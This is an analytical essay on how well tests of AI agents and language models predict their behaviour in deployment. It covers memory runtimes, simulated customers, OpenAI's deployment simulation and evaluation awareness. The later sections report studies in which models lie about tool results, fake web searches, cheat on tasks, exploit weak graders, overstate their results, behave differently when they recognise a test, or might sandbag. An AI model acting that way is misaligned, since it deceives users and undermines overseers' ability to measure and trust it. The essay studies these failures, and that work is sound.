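When policies vary widely in quality, a high correlation between simulated and real scores shows that the simulator can distinguish good policies from bad ones, but developers often need to choose between two good ones. A high correlation is especially easy to get when comparing different stages of training, since an early version of a policy is usually much worse than a late one. Reporting the simulator's typical error after fitting a line to the scores would be more useful, because a developer could compare that error with the difference in scores she cares about.

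The calculation also assumes that the simulator's errors are unrelated to how each policy works. If one policy relies on something that only the test environment provides, its score can be badly wrong even when the scores for all the others are accurate.

### When the environment keeps the agent's notes

We saw earlier that a test on independent cases can rank agents wrongly if one of them uses memory. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest direct experiment on this. Its agents solve tasks by writing one short block of Python code per turn, which can call tools. In a persistent runtime, the variables an agent creates carry over to the next turn, while a stateless runtime erases them before each turn. In both, the task continues across turns and the agent can still read whatever its earlier code printed.

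In the main task, the agent must fill a knapsack from a set of 40 to 65 items. The agent has to inspect an item to learn its weight, value and class, and has to find out by trial and error which classes are allowed. The score is the value of the chosen items divided by the best possible value.

May and colleagues trained two agents from Qwen3-8B, a small model. One learned from 1,000 example runs in the persistent runtime, and the other from 1,000 runs on the same problems in the stateless runtime. They tested both agents in both runtimes on 25 new problems, with a cap of either 25 or 80 tool calls per turn.

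| Trained in | Tested in | Score, cap 25 | Tokens, cap 25 | Score, cap 80 | Tokens, cap 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.66 | 113,000 | 0.77 | 37,000 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.07 | 498,000 | 0.61 | 162,000 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.12 | 288,000 | 0.23 | 128,000 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.26 | 172,000 | 0.51 | 146,000 |

(Tokens are the chunks of text that the model reads and writes, so they measure cost.)

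With a cap of 25, the ranking depends on the runtime. The persistent-trained agent scores higher when variables survive (0.66 to 0.12) and lower when they don't (0.07 to 0.26), so an evaluator who tested only in the persistent runtime would choose the wrong agent for a stateless deployment. With a cap of 80, the persistent-trained agent scores higher in both runtimes, although its lead in the stateless one (0.61 to 0.51) is well within the uncertainty.

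The mismatch increases token use even when it lowers the score only a little. At either cap, the persistent-trained agent uses about 4.4 times as many tokens in the stateless runtime as in the persistent one. At a cap of 80, an evaluator who looked only at scores would miss most of the mismatch's effect.

The cap matters because this agent inspects all the items in one long loop and stores the results in a variable. If the cap is 80, the loop usually fits into one turn, so after each reset the agent can rebuild its table and go on. If the cap is 25, the runtime stops the loop partway and erases the partial table, and the agent starts again from the top of the list. It made 681 inspections per problem on average but saw only about 26 different items. Giving it four times as many turns did not help.

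Losing the table explains only part of the lost quality. The items the agent had inspected already contained a solution worth 71% of the best possible value, but the agent hardly ever got as far as choosing well among them. When May and colleagues kept the variables after the cap interrupted a turn, the agent recovered only 17% of the lost quality. Telling the agent which variables had survived made it restart much less often but did not improve its score. The agent seems to have learned how to use a table that is always there, but not how to resume an interrupted job.

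The quality gap also widened at the lower cap in a second set of runs and with two other base models. It did not widen in two other kinds of task, where the agent's code rarely or never reached the cap, though each kind had only 16 problems. A mismatch in memory therefore doesn't have to hurt much. In these experiments, the collapse occurred when the cap interrupted the agent's work and only the persistent runtime let it resume.

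May and colleagues point out that each runtime came with its own instructions and examples, and that the stateless training runs were about 2.3 times as long. We therefore can't say how much of the difference comes from the variables alone. Whatever the cause, the same two agents ranked in opposite orders in two environments that a benchmark might easily fail to distinguish.

Keeping state between whole tasks seems to have a milder effect. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares five agents on a stream of tasks, with their state either kept or reset between tasks. Keeping state made all five faster on average, mainly because they reached a first valid solution sooner, but it did not consistently improve their final results. So if deployment keeps state, a test with resets is probably a better guide to final quality than to speed. It may still exaggerate the gaps between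 agents, because within the Claude and GPT families, the agents that did worse with resets had more room to improve.

### Simulated customers

In conversations, the user is the hardest part of the environment to copy. τ-bench, a popular benchmark for customer-service agents, has a language model play the customer. The agent looks up orders or flight bookings, follows the company's rules and changes a database, and a program checks the result. Two groups of researchers replaced the simulated customer with people.

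Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed the model that plays the customer and kept GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate on the 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. So if two labs test their agents with different simulated customers, one agent's lead of up to 9 points may come from the difference in customers.

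They then recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria (around 40 in most groups), who each attempted 4 of 18 retail tasks. The tasks spanned six difficulty levels, set by how many of five runs the agent had completed with GPT-4o as the customer. With American users, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had failed all five runs, and 39% of the time on moderately difficult tasks, where it had completed three of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that testing with simulated customers underestimates the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderate ones. For users in the other three countries, it also overestimated the success rate on easy tasks.

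Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time fails five runs in a row 33% of the time, so the "0%" tasks probably include some that it can solve. Similarly, tasks with five successes out of five will tend to look worse in any later test. Ruling this out would require running the simulator again on the chosen tasks and comparing the results from people with those new runs. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain by this kind of selection. The average over all retail tasks was about 68%, so new runs would be more likely to raise the 60% figure than to lower it. But there were only three tasks at each level.

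The errors also differed between groups of users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged across difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A simulator that was right on average could still be wrong for a deployment that serves mainly one group.

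In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States act as customers across all 165 retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose models. It succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following the task instructions.

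They also measured the gap in success rate between simulated users and people, averaged across difficulty levels that did not depend on a single simulator. The gap was 9.6 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for GPT-5.1. Different groups of people doing the same tasks differed by 8.1 points, so by this measure GPT-4o stood in for people almost as well as other people did.

The simulators probably made the agent's job easier because they were cooperative. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one example, a simulated customer returned an air purifier in three turns. A person with the same task took eight turns, giving a name and postcode in one message and other details only when asked. A conversation with a real person therefore depends more on what the agent asks and remembers.

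Neither comparison can show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, because people talked to only one agent in each. Tests with simulated customers could rank the wrong agent first. Suppose agent A asks for missing details and succeeds 80% of the time, whether or not the customer supplies them at first. Agent B guesses, and succeeds 84% of the time with full details and 40% without. If simulated customers always give full details, B scores higher, 84% to 80%. If half of the real customers leave something out, A does better with them, 80% to 62%.

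Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulated customers, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to check whether the ranking holds. This is much cheaper than a full human study, but the small set will again make it hard to distinguish agents that perform similarly. Developers can also replay real conversations instead of simulating them, though replaying has its own problems.

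### From one benchmark to another

Agent rankings vary between benchmarks, so they are not a stable property of the agents. Reported correlations between agent benchmarks range from 0.32 to 0.85. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two agents picked at random would come out in the same order on both benchmarks about 60% of the time at a correlation of 0.32 and a little over 80% of the time at 0.85, compared with 50% by chance.

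When the correlation between two benchmarks is low, a developer can't assume that the winner on one is the best agent for a different kind of work. Neither benchmark is necessarily wrong, since one may test coding and the other customer service. Even a correlation of 0.85 is weak evidence for choosing between the top two agents, because most of the agreement may come from weak agents doing badly on both.

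### Training an agent to be easy to test

So far, the agent has been fixed and the evaluator has had to find a test that suits it. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes the reverse, which is to train the agent so that a limited test predicts how well it will do in deployment. (This has nothing to do with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.)

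The method uses an assessment environment, which may differ from deployment, and a predictor. The agent acts for a few episodes in the assessment environment, and the predictor uses the results to estimate the agent's return in deployment. Training rewards the agent for a high return and penalises it for being hard to predict. In outline, it maximises

expected return in deployment − λ × (predicted return − actual return)²,

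where λ sets how much predictability is worth.

For example, suppose one policy has a return of 0.90 in deployment but the test predicts 0.70, while another has a return of 0.85 and the test predicts 0.84. With λ = 1, the objective is 0.86 for the first policy and about 0.85 for the second, so training selects the first. With λ = 5, the objective is 0.70 for the first and still about 0.85 for the second, so training selects the second, even though its deployment return is 0.05 lower, because the test predicts its return more accurately.

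The paper's theory and experiments both show this trade-off when the predictor is fixed, because the agent then has to behave in ways the predictor can already predict. To lessen the trade-off, the researchers trained the predictor and the agent together, so each could adapt to the other. This greatly reduced prediction error in problems with both discrete and continuous actions, while keeping returns competitive with those of ordinary training.

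A small loss in performance may be worthwhile if it gives a developer a reliable test for certifying an agent before release. But reducing the prediction error during training requires some measure of the actual return, and therefore access to the deployment environment or a good model of it. If users or conditions change after training, the agent may still behave the same way in the assessment environment, in which case the predictor will give the same estimate even though the actual return has changed.

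## How well do tests of language models predict their behaviour in use?

A company about to release a new language model usually has a log of conversations with the previous one. It can give the new model the start of each conversation, let it write the next reply, and count how often that reply is bad. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and has compared the resulting forecasts with what happened after release.

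Testing a new model on past conversations avoids two of the problems described earlier. The conversations contain roughly the mix of requests the model will get in use, and each request comes with the real messages that led up to it. But the new model's replies cannot change what users write next.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

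1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep everything up to and including the chosen message (the prefix), and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. For each known kind, have a language model grade every reply using a fixed prompt. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
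5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about what a tool returned. The data exclude business customers, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

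The same grader produces both the forecast and the rate measured in use, so comparing them cannot reveal the grader's errors. If the grader misses half of all lies, it will probably miss about half in both, and the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate of lying is about twice as high.

### How good were the forecasts?

The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. All figures are rates per 100,000 replies.

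| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly the observed tripling in the rate of lying about tools. But its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times too low. A developer who relied on that forecast to keep calculator hacking below 20 cases per 100,000 replies would have approved the model and then found the rate well above the limit.

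Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with two simpler methods. The first uses "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that drew bad replies from earlier models. In 13 cases, the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between releases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

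In three of the five cases that only the simulation got right, the misbehaviour was extremism. No model had failed any challenging prompt about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. This is a weakness of a small test set that a larger one might have fixed. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

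The other simple method assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was not significantly better than this (p = 0.66). It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable the real counts would be if the forecast were true, so it depends mostly on large errors for common misbehaviours. The simulation gained about as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts, so calculator hacking decided which method had the better average. Because so few categories determined the result, the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

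The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 rates that moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the nine that moved less. The comparison for the larger changes favours the simulation, because assuming no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for every rate in that group. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change.

Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and the last section showed that a wide spread makes a high correlation easy to get. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that rates stay the same as the previous model's. The median error is also about the same for both, a factor of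 1.5. Most of the correlation therefore comes from knowing which misbehaviours are common, which the previous model's rates already show.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also not all made before its release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods:

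| Forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against challenging prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First set, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Second set, results unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the simulation look worse. Williams and colleagues made them after seeing the results, so they say the final comparison with challenging prompts should not count as confirmation. The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either method.

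Replaying conversations can also reveal a misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before release. This is only one success, identified in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so rare and serious failures need separate tests.

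### Why the largest errors occurred

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently or because the simulation doesn't reproduce how the model runs in the product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations after release. They then had three rates for each misbehaviour:

- A: GPT-5.4's simulated replies in GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast)
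- B: GPT-5.4's simulated replies in its own conversations
- C: GPT-5.4's real replies

The ratio of the forecast to the real rate is

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

A and B use the same model and the same simulation, so the ratio A/B measures the effect of the conversations. B and C use the same model and conversations from the same deployment, so B/C measures the effect of the simulated environment. The two effects can partly or fully cancel. If the old conversations halve a rate and the simulation doubles it, the forecast is correct only because the two errors happen to offset each other.

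The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because the simulation generated replies through different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also depends on the browser tool, so a small difference in how the tool responds could have a large effect. Either way, copying the users well was not enough, because the model's tools and software are also part of the environment.

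The age of the conversations may also matter. The typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Part of this variation may come from updates to the instructions OpenAI gives its models rather than from users. It still suggests that a developer should replay the most recent conversations, and that even a perfect forecast for one week may be wrong for another.

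### Conversations that the old model never had

Replaying logged conversations and regenerating one reply in each doesn't capture how a model's replies affect what users send next. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests, but to 1 in 100 requests from people who have come to trust it with something difficult. If 1% of the logged requests come from such people, a replay predicts about 20 harmful replies per 100,000. If the new model is so helpful that these requests rise to 10%, the real rate is about 109 per 100,000. The replay misses this increase because every conversation up to the tested reply was with the previous model, so it doesn't reflect the trust users would develop in the new one.

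Williams and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. The effect might be small in ordinary chats, or the simulated users might not have reacted as real ones do, a problem that also arose with simulated customers.

A more general objection is that we can't work out from past conversations alone what process will produce future ones. Suppose the old model always refuses to discuss doses of medicine. Some users might ask a riskier question after getting a good answer, but the old model never gives them an answer, so the log looks the same whether or not such users exist. If the new model does answer, its conversations will depend on whether such users exist, and we can't find that out by collecting more data from the old model.

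This is logically correct, but it doesn't show how large the error is in practice. Checking a forecast after release provides evidence that the log can't, because the check includes conversations with the new model, GPT-5.4, and these contain users' reactions to its earlier replies. If those reactions had greatly changed how often it misbehaved, replaying its own conversations would have given very different rates from replaying GPT-5.2's. The largest difference was a factor of about 2.5, so for these 20 misbehaviours and this release, the process that produced the conversations had not changed enough to ruin the forecasts.

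There are two reasons not to rely too much on these results. First, the real conversations come from about one to three weeks after release, and users may take longer to learn what a new model can do. Second, GPT-5.4 did much the same job as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do, such as a new set of tools. Developers would most want a reliable forecast when such a change happens. Past accuracy is a reason to trust the next forecast only if the next release resembles the earlier ones. If it doesn't, the check comes too late to protect the first users.

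### Simulating the tools

Replay is much harder for coding agents because they may call hundreds of tools in one session. If the new agent runs a different command from the old one, the log doesn't contain the result. Letting an unreleased agent run its commands on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the results of the tool calls. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used its coding agent, Codex, and gave the simulating model four aids:

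- the original session, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that didn't need a network
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, researchers showed GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulation used none of the four aids, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When the simulation used all four, that rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

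This is a strong result, but it shows only that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the endings apart. A better judge might find differences it missed. The original session is least useful when the new agent does something the old one didn't, which is often what a developer wants to learn about.

A more direct check is to compare misbehaviour rates in simulation with the real ones. When GPT-5.4 continued its own past coding sessions with simulated tools, the rates were close, and OpenAI describes them as just about within the error bars. This was the easiest case for the tool simulator, because the same model had produced the original sessions.

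### Old public chats as a substitute

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat is a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 in which volunteers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

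On average, the forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, which is significantly better than chance but too unreliable to be the only basis for choosing between models. In another post on the experiment, OpenAI reports that the forecasts were worst where use has changed most since the WildChat data was collected, especially for technical and agentic kinds of misbehaviour.

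A model's private reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from an honest mistake, but outsiders usually can't read it. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned actions rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

The loss from using such old chats is modest, so an outside group could use them to look for large problems and to compare companies. However, nobody has checked whether the chats predict the behaviour of other companies' models as well as they do for OpenAI's.

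### Models that recognise a test

Conversations from real use have the further advantage that the model is less likely to detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). If it does detect the test and acts differently, its score measures its behaviour in a situation that may rarely occur in deployment.

By 2025, some language models could often tell tests from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports a study from that year in which models read 1,000 transcripts and judged which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents' work. The models also guessed "test" too often.

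Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They gave each transcript to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test. They searched the original model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also searched it for what OpenAI calls metagaming, any reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test.

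| Source of transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for gaming the score | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

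GPT-5.2 identified nearly every ordinary test as a test when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. If a detector labels 99% of test transcripts and 5% of real ones as tests, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.94. The simple bound described earlier on the change in score is then almost the whole range of scores, so it is useless. Reweighting won't help either, because almost no test cases look like deployment.

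A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily reason about being tested. One model identified every SWE-Bench transcript as a test when asked, but its reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. A model may also reason about grading and still solve the problem in the same way. Researchers have to measure the model's behaviour to know whether awareness distorts a result.

The similar rates for real and replayed conversations are reassuring but partly inevitable, because neither kind contains exam questions and a detector that looks for exam questions will classify both as real. A harder test would give the detector a real reply and a replayed one side by side, as in the experiment with simulated tools.

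The advantage of replay may also shrink as models improve. In December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that inconsistencies in simulated tool results can reveal that a session is artificial, even when the task comes from real use. Later models may detect simulations that GPT-5.4 did not. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

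### Six models that did worse in the test

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test with how they behaved when they faced comparable decisions in real use. It reported that all six behaved worse in the test. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

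Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a comparison between a test of whether agents respect the warnings they meet while working and real cases from anonymised Codex logs. The models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. Their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

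Hsu and Arnesen think the important factor is what a model believes the test is for. In some test runs, the model wrongly guessed that the test was about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page to take control of an agent. It is easy to see how this would lower the score. A warning in a file is also text that the user didn't write, and an agent that suspects an attack should ignore such text. Infobae gives these success rates:

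| The model's guess | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| The test is about respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| The test is about resisting prompt injection | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

This comparison alone doesn't show that the guess caused the failures. Some warnings may look more like an attack, which would make the model both guess wrongly and ignore them. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment in which they varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that this was a test did not significantly change its success rate. Naming the correct objective raised the rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it substantially.

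The experiment shows that an agent's beliefs about a test's objective can change its behaviour, but it may exaggerate the size of this effect in normal tests. Telling an agent that the test measures whether it respects warnings is close to telling it to respect them, and an agent that works out the objective for itself gets no such hint.

Something other than awareness may explain part of the gap. Infobae reports that Hsu and Arnesen describe the match between test cases and real cases as approximate. If the test's warnings were harder to interpret than those in the logs, every model would score lower in the test even if none of them detected that it was a test. The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often stated a wrong objective, which supports Hsu and Arnesen's explanation, but the evidence covers only six models.

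The test was still useful for comparing models, even though its scores did not transfer. OpenAI said in December that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. But the gap between test scores and real use varied by up to 27 points between models, so two models with test scores closer than that could swap places. This variation also makes it hard to correct a new model's score by adding a typical gap.

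### Which way does awareness push the result?

Other models behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post its author calls very tentative, tested two of Anthropic's models on a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That sentence reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of runs for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

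This result seems to contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely mentioning a test has no significant effect. But the sentence also said what the benchmark measured, and a model could easily infer from this that it shouldn't cheat. Both results may be consistent with a model's behaviour depending more on what it believes the objective is than on whether it is being tested. This is only one possible explanation, because the studies also used different models and tasks.

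Fable 5.2 may also be an example of test awareness distorting a ranking. On peralice's full set of tempting tasks, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark with flawed scoring, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders and overstates its results about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, the tempting tasks mostly measure whether a model recognises the temptation as a trap, and Fable 5.2's 20-point lead would not carry over to real work.

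A visible test can also cause bad behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but it would help if the prompt said that its answer would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. A test with an obvious grader would greatly overestimate the danger this model poses to ordinary users, but its behaviour in graded work would not show up in a test without one.

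An evaluator who finds that a model is aware of being tested still doesn't know whether its score is too high or too low. Company reports don't always settle this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of audit transcripts, the tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a real choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse those choices were than they would otherwise have been.

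Measures of test awareness may also be too low. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities could deliberately underperform, making it look safer than it is.

Hsu and Arnesen compared the same decisions in tests and in real use. This method measures the gap in behaviour without having to detect the model's reasoning. OpenAI has begun to track this gap. The comparison is possible only once the model is in use, and only for decisions that come up often enough there.
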